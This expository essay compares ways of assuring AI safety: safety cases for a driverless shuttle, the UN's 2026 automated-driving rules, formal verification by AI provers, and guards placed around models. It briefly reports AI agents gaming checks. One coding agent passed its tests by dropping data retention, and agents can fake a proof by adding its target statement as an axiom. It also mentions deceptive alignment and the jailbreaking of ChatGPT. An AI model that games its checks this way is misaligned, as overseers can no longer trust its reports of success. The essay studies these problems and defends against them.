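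The weakest step in the argument is the inference from the test encounters to the people on the route. Spread evenly over 160 combinations, 3,000 encounters come to about 19 each. After 19 successes in a row, the detector could still miss up to 15% of the people in one combination, such as wheelchair users half hidden by a hedge with the sun behind them. The limit of one in 1,000 holds only if the mix of people on the route resembles the mix in the test, and two weeks of video cannot show who will be on the route in another season. Thousands more encounters of the same kind would lower the limit but would not make this inference any stronger.

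### What the standards require

UL 4600, a voluntary American standard first published in 2020, applies this approach to a whole autonomous product. It requires a safety case and an independent assessment of that case, and it lists topics the case must cover, including sensors, machine learning, maintenance and the behaviour of other road users. The lists help teams catch hazards they might otherwise forget. UL 4600 does not prescribe a design or set a maximum crash rate, so the maker must choose and defend its own measure of "safe enough".

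ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. According to Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025) in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, it extends the development process of ISO 26262 to AI. Engineers must identify hazards specific to the AI's behaviour, define the boundary between the AI component and the rest of the car, check the quality and coverage of the training and test data, and monitor the component in use.

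AMLAS, a method that York researchers published in 2021, goes into more detail about a single trained model. It has six stages, and each produces part of the safety case:

1. Define the model's job and the hazards it could contribute to.
2. Turn the system's safety requirements into requirements for the model, such as reporting pedestrians at 20 metres.
3. Specify what data the model needs, then collect and check them.
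4. Train the model and record the reasons for the design choices.
5. Verify the model against its requirements with data that the developers did not use in training.
6. Install it in the system and check that it still meets its requirements there.

A team that followed AMLAS would still have to decide how many images of wheelchair users were enough. Chen and colleagues note that the new kinds of evidence AMLAS requires are hard and expensive to produce, and that much of the work is manual. They also note that the method does not fully address models that keep learning while in use.

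AMLAS suits a model trained for one purpose. Companies increasingly build products on general-purpose models, whose developers did not know what the final product would be. The BIG argument ("balanced, integrated and grounded") extends the safety case to these models by combining four arguments:

- The ethics argument weighs safety against other values, such as privacy and fairness, and explains why the people affected should accept the trade-offs.
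- The system argument covers the hazards of the whole product and the controls on them, including backups and human oversight.
- The argument for a purpose-specific model covers its data, requirements and tests, and follows AMLAS.
- The argument for a general-purpose model covers its dangerous capabilities and the guardrails on them. The evidence comes from capability tests, independent audits and red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make the model misbehave.

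Habli and colleagues developed this structure because work on safety cases for the most capable models had dealt almost entirely with large-scale dangers, such as helping someone make biological weapons. A model could pass every test for those dangers and still misread a road sign or a patient's chart. The system argument has to cover such errors because their consequences depend on the product the model is built into.

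### The UN regulations of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulation adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems, and the safety case is central to them. The forum adopted two instruments because countries approve cars under two treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that require an authority to approve a vehicle before sale and that recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 also accommodates countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

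The law firm Sidley (2026) describes the draft of the global regulation in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, and UN News lists much the same duties in its report on the adopted rules, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*. Manufacturers must:

- run a safety management system that covers the vehicle's whole life, with regular independent audits
- write a safety case showing that the driving system is free from unreasonable risk in its operational design domain
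- test the system in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and show that the simulations are credible
- monitor the vehicles in service, investigate safety-related events and report them to the authorities
- fit a recorder that stores safety-related data.

Authorities can audit the evidence and ask for demonstrations or further tests, but the rules contain few fixed pass marks. The draft requires that "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision", for example, but sets no number of test miles or maximum error rate for this. Sidley found no objective, quantitative performance requirements. This was deliberate. Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the UN forum in March that the regulations relied more on the management system, the safety case and in-service reporting than on strict pass/fail tests, according to a session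 report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026).

The general benchmark is a "competent and careful human driver". Consumer Reports (2026) objected that regulators cannot enforce a comparison with a hypothetical driver without objective ways to measure it. Some authorities are trying to develop such measures. According to the UK Department for Transport's consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026), the Dutch vehicle authority is considering how to assess lane-keeping systems and defines a competent and careful driver as one good enough to enter training as a driving examiner. The department proposes to judge cars by their behaviour, including vehicle control, anticipation of hazards and treatment of other road users.

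A fixed test would be easier to enforce, but manufacturers could design cars to pass it, and it would not cover hazards its designers had not foreseen. Reviewers of a safety case have to decide how much evidence is enough, so two authorities could reach different decisions about the same car. A guidance document of 13 November 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, is supposed to make these decisions more consistent. A European Commission paper from October still listed generating evidence for safety cases among the matters that needed more work.

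Neither instrument yet binds manufacturers everywhere. The United Nations (2026) notified countries of Regulation No. 185 on 30 July. It will take effect after six months unless more than a fifth of the treaty's members object. Countries that use the global regulation must each decide whether to put it into national law. Sidley thinks the United States almost certainly will not do so, although bills in Congress would require safety cases.

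### Leveson's objection and the Nimrod Review

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, criticized the basic idea of a safety case in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). People tend to look for evidence that supports what they already believe and to explain away the rest, which psychologists call confirmation bias. An engineer whose task is to show that a system is safe will therefore find reasons to think so. Leveson would rather engineers try to show that the system is unsafe, and she developed a hazard analysis method for that purpose.

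The claim about the shuttle's data coverage shows how this could happen. An engineer who wants to support it will count the images in each category and find them all full, while one who wants to refute it will stand beside the route in bad light and look for people who don't fit any category. Both can be honest and competent, but the second is much more likely to discover that the list of categories is incomplete.

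In the best-known example of a safety case failing, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006 after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared the aircraft's safety case for the Ministry of Defence only a few years earlier. The official Nimrod Review (2009), led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the people responsible had assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for more than 30 years, and had treated the case as paperwork to document that belief. The review concluded that a careful safety case would have revealed the fire hazard and prevented the loss.

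The Nimrod's long operating record contributed to the problem. Engineers took its decades of flying as a sign that few hazards were left to find, although design changes had created a fire hazard that had not yet destroyed an aircraft.

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep written arguments but proposed replacing safety cases with shorter "risk cases" that would concentrate on what could go wrong. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the Ministry of Defence later considered and rejected that idea.

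One accident cannot show how often safety cases fail, and nobody has good figures on their success rate. Habli and colleagues, who favour safety cases, accept that there is little robust evidence that they are effective as a form of regulation, and add that industries have adopted them mainly because the idea seems sensible. Confirmation bias can also affect a hazard analysis if the company paying for it hopes to launch soon. Leveson's objection is therefore strongest against a safety case that the maker writes at the end of development, when a bad finding would be most expensive.

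### Looking for reasons to be wrong

Assurance 2.0, a framework by the computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, requires its users to look for defeaters as part of the safety case. Defeaters are reasons why a claim might be false or an argument might fail. Users must refute each one or openly accept it as a remaining risk. For the shuttle, one defeater is that nobody in the test recordings was lying on the ground. The maker could test the detector with dummies on the road, or explain why it accepts the risk.

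The framework also sorts the steps of an argument into five kinds, which Chen and colleagues set out. In the shuttle's case they would look like this:

| Step | What it does | Example from the shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| Concretion | Makes a vague claim specific | "Early enough" becomes "at 20 metres" |
| Decomposition | Splits a claim into simpler ones | The top claim becomes four smaller claims |
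| Substitution | Replaces one claim with an equivalent or more useful one | A claim about people on the route becomes a claim about test encounters |
| Calculation | Derives a claim from numbers | 3,000 clean encounters become a limit of one in 1,000 |
| Evidence incorporation | Connects a claim to evidence | The test log supports the number of clean encounters |

The substitution is the weakest step in the shuttle's safety case. Because the case lists it as a separate step, the maker has to justify it and a reviewer knows to check it.

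Bloomfield and Rushby want a case to be so thorough that no credible new information would overturn its conclusion. This is hard to achieve on an open road. Chen and colleagues, who include an engineer at the driverless-car company Wayve, report that users of Assurance 2.0 still have trouble measuring confidence, handling defeaters and avoiding confirmation bias. A team that wants approval could fill its case with defeaters it already knows how to refute. Chen and colleagues propose a checklist that covers people, machines, methods, materials, measurements and the environment at each stage of development. The checklist would make a team less likely to forget a whole topic, but the team could still miss a specific hazard within one, such as a low sun under "environment".

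Independent assessors have less reason than the manufacturer to want a favourable answer. Consumer Reports told the US road safety regulator that without independent review, safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations", with the manufacturer alone deciding whether its cars were safe enough. But the Nimrod safety case had an independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ, whose staff approved BAE's work without having read its reports. An assessor needs time, access to the underlying data and the power to refuse approval, as well as independence.

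A maker can also keep testing its claims after launch. If 20 people a day crossed the shuttle's path and the claimed limit were correct, staff would expect at most 0.6 late reports a month. The chance of three or more in a month would then be only about 2%, so three would be a good reason to reopen the case and perhaps suspend the service. UL 4600 calls measures of this kind safety performance indicators.

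The most useful indicators would give a warning before anyone was hurt. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the European Commission tested two of them on a data set of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. They were the distance to the vehicle ahead and the time until a collision if neither vehicle changed course. When the researchers compared a crash with a stretch of normal driving, the distance measure ranked the crash as more dangerous about 88% of the time, and the time measure about 83%. These are good results, but most warnings could still be false alarms because normal driving is so much more common than crashing.

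### Cars that follow spoken instructions

The shuttle's safety case depends on a separate detector whose job people can describe. Some newer cars instead use a single model to turn camera images into steering commands. In October 2026, Japan asked the UN drafting group to consider whether these end-to-end systems need their own rules, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Japan was concerned that investigators might not be able to see how the model reached a decision, reproduce its behaviour or find the root cause of an accident.

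Models that also take instructions in ordinary language add another difficulty. In *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) wrote a safety case for one of them, SimLingo, which drives a car using camera images and instructions and comments on what it is doing. SimLingo would be useless if it refused every instruction, but obeying every instruction would be dangerous, because a passenger might tell it to reverse without noticing a pedestrian behind the car.

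Yu and colleagues listed nine situations, including changing lanes, overtaking and reversing, and considered what a dangerous instruction could cause in each. Their hazard analysis also covered safe instructions, which conventional methods leave out. They then built two reusable argument patterns, one for rejecting dangerous instructions and one for accepting safe ones.

Yu and colleagues' top claim is that SimLingo is sufficiently safe to use, but their case applies only to CARLA, a driving simulator, so it contains no evidence about real roads. They leave ambiguous instructions, deliberately misleading ones and the handling of uncertainty to future work. They also found that whether an instruction is safe depends heavily on the situation, so someone has to label instructions as safe or dangerous in context. For example, "turn left" is safe at an empty junction but dangerous with a cyclist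 alongside. This is the same specification problem as the pedestrian detector's, but harder because there is no limit to the number of possible instructions.

### Safety cases for frontier models

Anthropic and Google DeepMind include safety cases in their safety policies for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. The UK's AI Security Institute has published templates and sketches of such cases. Feakins and colleagues examined this work from the perspective of safety engineering and found that it often lacks features that other industries consider essential.

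One safety case template supports the claim "This AI System poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" directly with evidence, without an argument connecting the two. An argument is needed because an attack may fail in testing if the model lacks the ability, but also if the testers gave it poor tools or too little time. The argument would have to rule out the other explanations before anyone could conclude that the model was incapable. Even then, the conclusion would apply only to that model with the tools it had in the test.

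Feakins and colleagues also object that most of these cases begin when the model is finished. Engineers trust an aircraft engine partly because they know what its designers did at each stage to reduce the risk of failure. Testing the finished engine is only one part of the case. A comparable case for a frontier model would cover the choice of training data, changes the developers made when they found a dangerous ability, and the organisation's decisions. If the case contains only tests of the finished model, its main argument is that the developers looked for problems and did not find any.

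Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has criticised safety cases for frontier models on grounds similar to Leveson's. Greenblatt thinks that writing them harms developers' reasoning, and that developers should focus on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way to gather evidence about risk throughout development. Their example covers two hazards: help with weapons of mass destruction, and deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well when observed while pursuing other aims. The example builds on earlier theoretical sketches, so it shows how to organise such an argument but does not show that any existing model is safe.

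Lee and colleagues also point out that when a company builds a product on a language model it rents access to, the supplier may change the model without notice. The company's test results then apply to a model that its customers no longer use. Aircraft engineers can avoid this problem by writing a case for one version of the software and keeping that version in service. There may also be no correct answers to test against. Lee and colleagues applied their templates to an AI system that evaluates bids for government contracts, a task on which experts can disagree. For systems like this, a company can often claim only that the AI does no worse than the people or software it replaces, and nobody may have formally assessed how well they did the job.

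## The view that mathematical proof is needed

A test shows what a system did with the inputs it was given. Even a short program accepts far more inputs than anyone could try, since a list of ten 32-bit whole numbers has about 2 × 10^96 possible values. Supporters of formal verification want a proof that covers every input. Lorica (2026), in *Maybe we’ve been thinking about verification backwards*, describes a coding agent that sped up a database sixfold by dropping the requirement to keep any data. That made the database useless, but it still passed its tests.

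Attackers make untested inputs more dangerous, because someone who finds the one input in a trillion that makes a system fail can use it every time. Partly for this reason, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that testing alone cannot justify high confidence in an AI system. It notes that users got round ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, after months of evaluation. It also compares AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and a better theory of structures later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

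Until recently, proving most software correct cost too much. In *Prediction*, the computer scientist Kleppmann (2025) expects AI to change this because language models are learning to write proofs. He writes that "it doesn't matter if they hallucinate nonsense", because a small program called a proof checker rejects any step that does not follow. He would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review it. In *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, Gavran (2026) adds that programmers understand less of the code when AI agents write it, so they need some other reason to trust it.

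### Proving that a function sorts

Suppose a coding agent has to write a function that puts a list of numbers in ascending order. The obvious specification is that the output must be in order:

for all positions i < j, output[i] ≤ output[j]

The agent could satisfy this with a function that ignores its input and returns an empty list. An empty list has no two numbers in the wrong order, so the checker would accept the proof. If the specification also required the output to be as long as the input, the function could return a row of zeros. Requiring the same values as well would still not be enough, because the function could turn [3, 1, 3] into [1, 1, 3]. The specification has to count the copies of each value:

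for every value v, count(v, output) = count(v, input)

With this condition added to the first, the only correct output for [3, 1, 3] is [1, 3, 3].

One way to sort a list is to set the first number aside, sort the rest, and then insert the first number just before the first item that is at least as large. The proof that this method works starts with the insertion step. Everything before the inserted number is smaller and everything after it is at least as large, so the list stays in order and gains exactly one copy of that number. An empty list is already sorted. If the method can sort any list of k numbers, it can also sort any list of k + 1, because it sorts all but the first number correctly and then inserts the first. It therefore works for lists of every length.

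Programmers write such proofs in languages that let a computer check them. In Lean, Rocq (formerly called Coq) and Isabelle, the programmer supplies the main steps. Dafny and Verus pass most of the work to an automatic solver, but the programmer often has to add hints, such as a statement that stays true each time the program repeats a loop.

Even the repaired specification omits things a user would care about, such as running time, so a function that took a thousand years to sort a list would satisfy it.

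### What seL4 and CompCert achieved

seL4 is an operating-system kernel, the innermost program, which controls what every other program on a computer can do. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) puts the cost of verifying its 8,700 lines of C at 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or 23 lines of proof for each line of code. The main proof shows that the code does what an abstract description of the kernel requires. *PROMISE* (2026), which uses 223 seL4 theorems to test AI provers, notes that the project also has proofs about access control, the flow of information between programs, and the compiled machine code.

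DARPA, the US defence research agency, put the seL4 kernel and other verified components into real vehicles, including a helicopter, and had professional hackers try to break in. The components held up under sustained attack, according to Ammann in *Safeguarded AI*, the plan of a British research programme.

CompCert is a compiler that translates C programs into machine code, with a proof that the machine code behaves as the C program does. The proof has eight times as many lines as the compiler, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025). In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah tested many compilers on randomly generated programs, and every compiler mistranslated some of them. CompCert's mistranslations came from parts that its proof did not cover, and after its developers fixed these, six years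 of processor time revealed no others. This is unusually good evidence that verification works, because outsiders looked for faults by another method and found none in the parts the proof covered.

### How much cheaper proofs have become

DafnyBench consists of 782 programs with missing hints, and a model must restore enough of them for Dafny to accept each proof. The best model solved 68% when researchers released the test in 2024. In a later run with newer models, the best model solved about 89% of the programs, and about 96% were solved by at least one model, according to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026).

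Writing the program as well as its proof is harder. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) gave models formal specifications and asked for both. The models succeeded on 82.2% of the tasks in Dafny, 44.2% in Verus and 26.8% in Lean. Verus proofs have to deal with machine details, such as sums too large for the computer to store, which Dafny avoids by using mathematical numbers. The Lean score was probably low because the models had trained mostly on mathematical proofs. GPT-5 was among the best models tested, and several generations have followed it.

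Around the same time, the verification company Galois reported in *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* that an agent could complete many complex proof steps but still needed an expert to manage it. Agents have since taken on much larger jobs. In *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026), they proved about 5,100 theorems in 125,000 lines. The project compared models on seven of its harder proofs, each of which would have taken a person hours to write.

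In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) announced that Anthropic and the company Theorem had proved security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The project also found bugs that had gone undetected for years. Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source*, reports that the proofs run to 180 million lines.

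In November, Google DeepMind published proofs about the encryption in the messaging app Signal. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that agents wrote about 6.5 million lines in a four-week project, though DeepMind's own announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), gives "over three million". The seL4 team produced about 10,000 lines per person-year, and at that rate 6.5 million lines would have taken 650 person-years. This comparison exaggerates the saving because AI proofs are wordier than human ones, but even a tenfold correction would leave 65 person-years of work.

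The same change has happened in mathematics. Anthropic used AI to generate 13 million lines of Lean that prove Fermat's Last Theorem, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean. Compiling them required a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Axiom Math, a company that builds AI for mathematics, has announced a checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose human version is more than 10,000 pages long. These results show that the length of a proof is no longer a good reason to go without one. They are weaker evidence about the effort of writing specifications, because mathematicians had already stated both theorems precisely.

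### What the checker leaves to people

A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement expresses what its author meant. Xena gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem. The formal statement, which looks right, is that a^n + b^n never equals c^n when a, b and c are natural numbers and n is at least 3. It is false in Lean because Lean's natural numbers include zero, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample.

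People would notice that mistake quickly, because nobody could prove the statement. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous, because it is easier to prove than the one its author intended. The sorting specification that accepted an empty list was too weak in this way.

Even experts may find a statement hard to check. The formal statement of Axiom's theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. According to Xena, nobody seems to have carefully checked the definitions that describe the sporadic groups, a family of exceptional cases. OpenAI recently released Lean code with 290 of its mathematical results, and in about 38 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that the code passed Lean's check could easily assume it.

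In security software, a mistake of this kind can make a proof worthless. *Quantum Cryptography and Autoformalization in Lean* (2026) describes an AI-written protocol in which two people agree on a secret key. The protocol calculated the key from both people's private data, although neither had access to both sets. Human reviewers caught the mistake. The proof checker would not have caught it, because a proof about a protocol that nobody can carry out may still be valid.

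Agents can also pass a proof check without proving the intended statement. Lean lets users add axioms, which it accepts without proof, so an agent could add the statement it was supposed to prove. *AXLE* (2026) describes a tool that rejects every axiom except three standard ones. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) reports false successes during work on CryptoProver, an AI system for verifying encryption libraries, and describes checks that reject any change that weakens the specification or adds assumptions. In CryptoProver, people write the specification, and the agent may change only the proof.

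The checker can also be wrong, though this is a smaller worry. Kleppmann considers it "virtually impossible" to get an invalid proof past one, but in 2026 Lean's developers had to deal with a soundness bug, a fault that could let a checker accept a proof of something false. People can inspect and retest a small checker far more easily than millions of lines of proof, so a serious mistake is more likely in the specification. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, think the bottleneck has moved to specifications and models because proofs are now easier to produce (*The proof is in the spec*, 2026). They still value AI-written proofs for finding bugs, and cite an Anthropic engineer who got 16 proposed fixes from a couple of short prompts.

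### Proofs about neural networks

A pedestrian detector is a mathematical function, so a verifier can calculate limits on its output for a whole range of inputs at once, even though the detector has no readable logic.

Suppose a car's camera estimates that a pedestrian is x metres away, and its laser scanner estimates y metres. A network with two neurons measures how far apart the estimates are, and the car brakes if the output exceeds 3.5.

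a = ReLU(x − y)

b = ReLU(y − x)

output = a + b

ReLU, a common operation in neural networks, keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Suppose the estimate x is between 4 and 6 and the estimate y is between 3 and 5. The engineers want to prove that no combination of these estimates will make the car brake.

| Quantity | Lowest value | Highest value |
|---|---|---|
| x − y | 4 − 5 = −1 | 6 − 3 = 3 |
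| a, after ReLU | 0 | 3 |
| y − x | 3 − 6 = −3 | 5 − 4 = 1 |
| b, after ReLU | 0 | 1 |
| output, a + b | 0 | 4 |

A few subtractions have covered infinitely many inputs, but the upper limit of 4 is above 3.5, so the proof fails. The network's output never actually exceeds 3.5. The calculation overestimated it by adding the highest value of a to the highest value of b, which never occur together because, for any input, either a or b is zero.

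The verifier can fix this by splitting the problem into two cases. If x is at least y, then b is zero and the output is at most 3. If x is less than y, then a is zero and the output is at most 1. In both cases the output is at most 3, which proves the property.

Each neuron that could be positive or zero may double the number of cases to check. A network with 300 such neurons could need 2^300 cases, or about 2 × 10^90. Practical tools avoid most of this doubling by calculating tighter limits and ruling out whole groups of cases.

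The best-known proofs concern ACAS Xu, a system that advises drones on how to avoid other aircraft. Its designers had calculated the best advice for each situation in advance, but the table storing it took up about two gigabytes, so engineers trained 45 small networks to approximate the table in about three megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons and takes five numbers, including the distance to the other aircraft and both speeds. It scores five pieces of advice, which range from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn left or right.

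In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford proved several properties of these networks with a method that splits a neuron only when necessary. For instance, they proved that one network always advises a strong right turn if another aircraft is near and approaching from the left. They also disproved the property that a network that had advised a weak left turn would repeat that advice or report no conflict when the vertical separation was large. The verifier found an input for which the network did neither. Some proofs took more than a day, and some attempts ran out of time.

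Each of these properties concerns one piece of advice at one moment. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe*, Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran (2022) studied what happens when an aircraft keeps following the advice as it flies. They found the compressed system unsafe, so proofs about individual outputs had not been enough to show that two aircraft would stay apart.

Verification tools can now handle much larger networks. One of the leading tools, α,β-CROWN, works on image classifiers with millions of weights, and the field's annual competition has included a classifier with about 138 million, though some language models have about a trillion. For image classifiers, the proofs usually cover small changes to a single photograph, for example that slightly brightening any of its pixels will not change the label. The maker of a pedestrian detector would want a proof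 that covers every image containing a pedestrian, but nobody can describe those images as ranges of pixel values.

Ammann accepts that directly proving a neural network will keep a power grid stable may not be feasible. She would instead have AI search for a certificate, a mathematical object that is hard to find but easier to check. A certificate might give every state of the grid a score, with all dangerous states above 100. If the grid's score starts below 100 and a proof shows that the network's actions can never raise it above 100, the grid stays safe. Engineers have long used such scoring functions for simpler controllers, and researchers now train neural networks to find them.

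### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend proofs from programs to their effects on the outside world. They call their approach guaranteed safe AI, and it has three components:

- The world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, including what is uncertain.
- The safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier produces a proof that the AI meets the specification in that world model, or a reliable upper limit on the chance that it does not.

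For a driverless car, the world model would cover the vehicle, the road, the weather and the possible behaviour of other people. The specification would be a "rulebook" in which some rules outrank others, so that avoiding a child could take priority over staying in lane. The verifier would check the driving system against the rulebook in a set of scenarios. Outside those scenarios, a backup system would meet a shorter list of essential rules.

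The components can vary in strength. A world model might be a simulator that nobody can interpret, a set of causal models that experts have checked, or a description derived from the laws of physics. Dalrymple and colleagues accept a sound limit on the probability of failure when a complete proof isn't feasible, but they do not count ordinary testing as a guarantee. The engineering applications they describe range from household robots to a computer that nobody can log into without the right credentials.

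The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds this approach through a programme called Safeguarded AI, which began in mid-2024 and should finish at the end of 2027. Dalrymple designed the programme and is now its technical adviser, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, and Nora Ammann now leads it. The original aim was to show that AI could do useful work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper".

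The programme changed course in November 2025. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose AI had improved so fast that training specialised models no longer seemed worthwhile. ARIA cancelled that work and moved its £18 million to tools that AI agents can use for modelling and proof. According to Ammann's plan of May 2026, international agreement on gatekeepers has also become less likely, so ARIA now aims to use the programme to make society more resilient. It is starting with cybersecurity and hopes to move on to energy, transport and medical devices. Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start because engineers can describe a program's behaviour much more precisely than what happens on a street.

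### Can anyone specify safe driving?

Critics doubt that anyone could write a complete specification for driving. A car has to break a rule against crossing a solid line when a broken-down lorry blocks the lane, and it may have to break a rule against stopping at a junction to let an ambulance pass. The UN draft rule that a car must not "cause a collision" leaves open what counts as causing one. Rules that are too simple also allow useless solutions. A car could obey a rule against hitting anyone by never leaving its garage, just as a function could obey a rule against putting two numbers in the wrong order by returning an empty list.

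Supporters reply that a specification can describe the whole car's behaviour even when nobody can specify its pedestrian detector, because a collision is much easier to define than a pedestrian. Parts of driving also have exact rules. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shai Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at the driving-technology company Mobileye proposed a formula for a safe following distance and rules for other common situations.

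A simplified version shows how such a rule works. Two cars are travelling at 20 metres a second (45 miles an hour). If the front car brakes at 8 metres per second squared, it stops in 20²/(2 × 8), or 25 metres. The driverless car behind it covers 10 metres in the half-second before it reacts. It then brakes at 5 metres per second squared, which takes 20²/(2 × 5), or 40 metres. It travels 50 metres in all, 25 metres further than the front car, so a gap of more than 25 metres guarantees that it will not hit the car in front.

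The guarantee covers only this manoeuvre. The car also relies on a detector to locate the vehicle ahead, and that detector has no complete specification. Defining a collision makes the goal precise, but engineers still need an assumption about the detector to prove that the car will meet that goal.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that specification is a problem for most approaches to AI safety. This is less true of operating records, because people can count crashes without first writing a rule for acceptable behaviour. But regulators and the public can inspect a written rule and object to it before anyone is hurt.

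### A proof about a dry road

Suppose the driverless car reaches a wet stretch of road where it can brake at only 4 metres per second squared. It now needs 60 metres to stop and could hit the car in front even with a 30-metre gap. The proof contains no mistake, but it assumes stronger braking than is possible on that road.

Engineers could prove the rule for the worst braking they expect. If the car can brake at 4 metres per second squared, the required gap is 35 metres. On ice, where it might brake at only 1 metre per second squared, the gap is 185 metres unless the engineers can also assume that the front car will brake more gently. In city traffic, other drivers would constantly pull into such a gap. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend including this kind of uncertainty in the world model, which either weakens the guarantee or makes the car drive more cautiously.

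They give a simple formula for the effect of a doubtful model. If the model has at most a chance ε of being wrong at each step, a proof that covers n steps holds in the real world with a probability of at least:

(1 − ε)^n

A car that makes ten decisions a second makes 36,000 in an hour. If the chance of error is one in a million per decision, the guarantee holds for the hour with a probability of at least 96.4%. To raise this to 99%, the engineers would have to reduce the chance of error to about one in 3.6 million per decision, and a proof cannot provide the evidence they would need for that figure.

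Supporters point out that every method relies on assumptions about the world and that a world model at least makes them explicit. The shuttle's safety case, for example, assumed that its test encounters resembled those with people on its route. But a road test can expose a car to something that nobody thought to put in a model, such as black ice under fallen leaves. With a proof, nobody will notice that a condition is missing from the model unless they compare the model with the road. Dalrymple and colleagues would therefore have the car check during use for signs that its model is wrong and hand over to a backup if it finds any.

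They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans would show that accurate world models are possible. That may be right, but the AI's knowledge might be in a form that people could not inspect. An inspector needs to understand the model before relying on a proof based on it.

### Faults outside the proof

Verified systems usually contain unverified parts. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three distributed systems, which coordinate many computers. All three had machine-checked proofs. The researchers found 16 bugs in the specifications, the verification tools, and the code that connected the verified parts to the network and operating system. They found none in the protocols that the proofs covered.

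A recent example is SP1 Hypercube, software that produces cryptographic evidence that a program ran correctly. In October 2025, its developer announced a project to verify all its core processing components. Gunton (2026), in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube*, later had to explain that the work had established strong security properties for only certain parts. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about verification but is not reassured to hear a system called "formally verified", because people mean very different things by the phrase.

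The Signal project shows how much such a label can leave out. DeepMind verified a small program that uses Signal's software library to set up a conversation between two people and exchange messages. The proofs do not cover the whole library or the generation of encryption keys. They depend on standard cryptographic assumptions and on about 26,000 lines of trusted specifications and rules for how the processor behaves. DeepMind tested the specifications by putting two old bugs back into the program, and the agents proved that each one broke a security property. This is good evidence that the specifications are strict enough to catch real mistakes, though two bugs are too few to show that they would catch them all.

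Supporters answer that the unverified part can shrink. DeepMind and Anthropic both checked compiled code, so the compiler no longer has to be trusted. Dalrymple and colleagues would also verify the hardware, since attackers have broken into verified systems by exploiting physical weaknesses in their chips. They would then combine proofs about sensors, processors and software into larger ones, although each guarantee would depend on the others' assumptions. Partial proofs are useful in the meantime. If a proof covers the code that parses incoming messages, reviewers and testers can spend their time on the rest.

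## The view that safeguards should not depend on the AI

If a car's AI misses a pedestrian, a simpler system may still brake in time to prevent injury. Some engineers would therefore spend less effort showing that the AI component is right and more making its mistakes harmless. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue for this approach in detail in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*.

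Proponents of this view start from the limits of testing. If engineers know only that a system has run for n hours without a failure, they can give it only about an even chance of running another n hours without one. If they were already 95% confident that it contained no faults, they could use the same test to predict about 10n hours without a failure. For aircraft controls and reactor shutdown systems, that earlier confidence comes from understanding the critical parts almost completely. Engineers know which hazards could arise, how the design deals with each one and why the finished code follows the design.

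Nobody understands a trained model well enough to rely on it, so Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that engineers should trust it as little as possible. They would surround it with simpler parts, which they call guards, and base the safety case on those. They welcome better training and testing of models but do not count it as assurance, and they consider guaranteed safe AI speculative. Guarding a system is also easier than proving it safe, because a guard has to check only the system's current situation, while a proof has to cover every situation the system might meet.

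### A simple controller behind an advanced one

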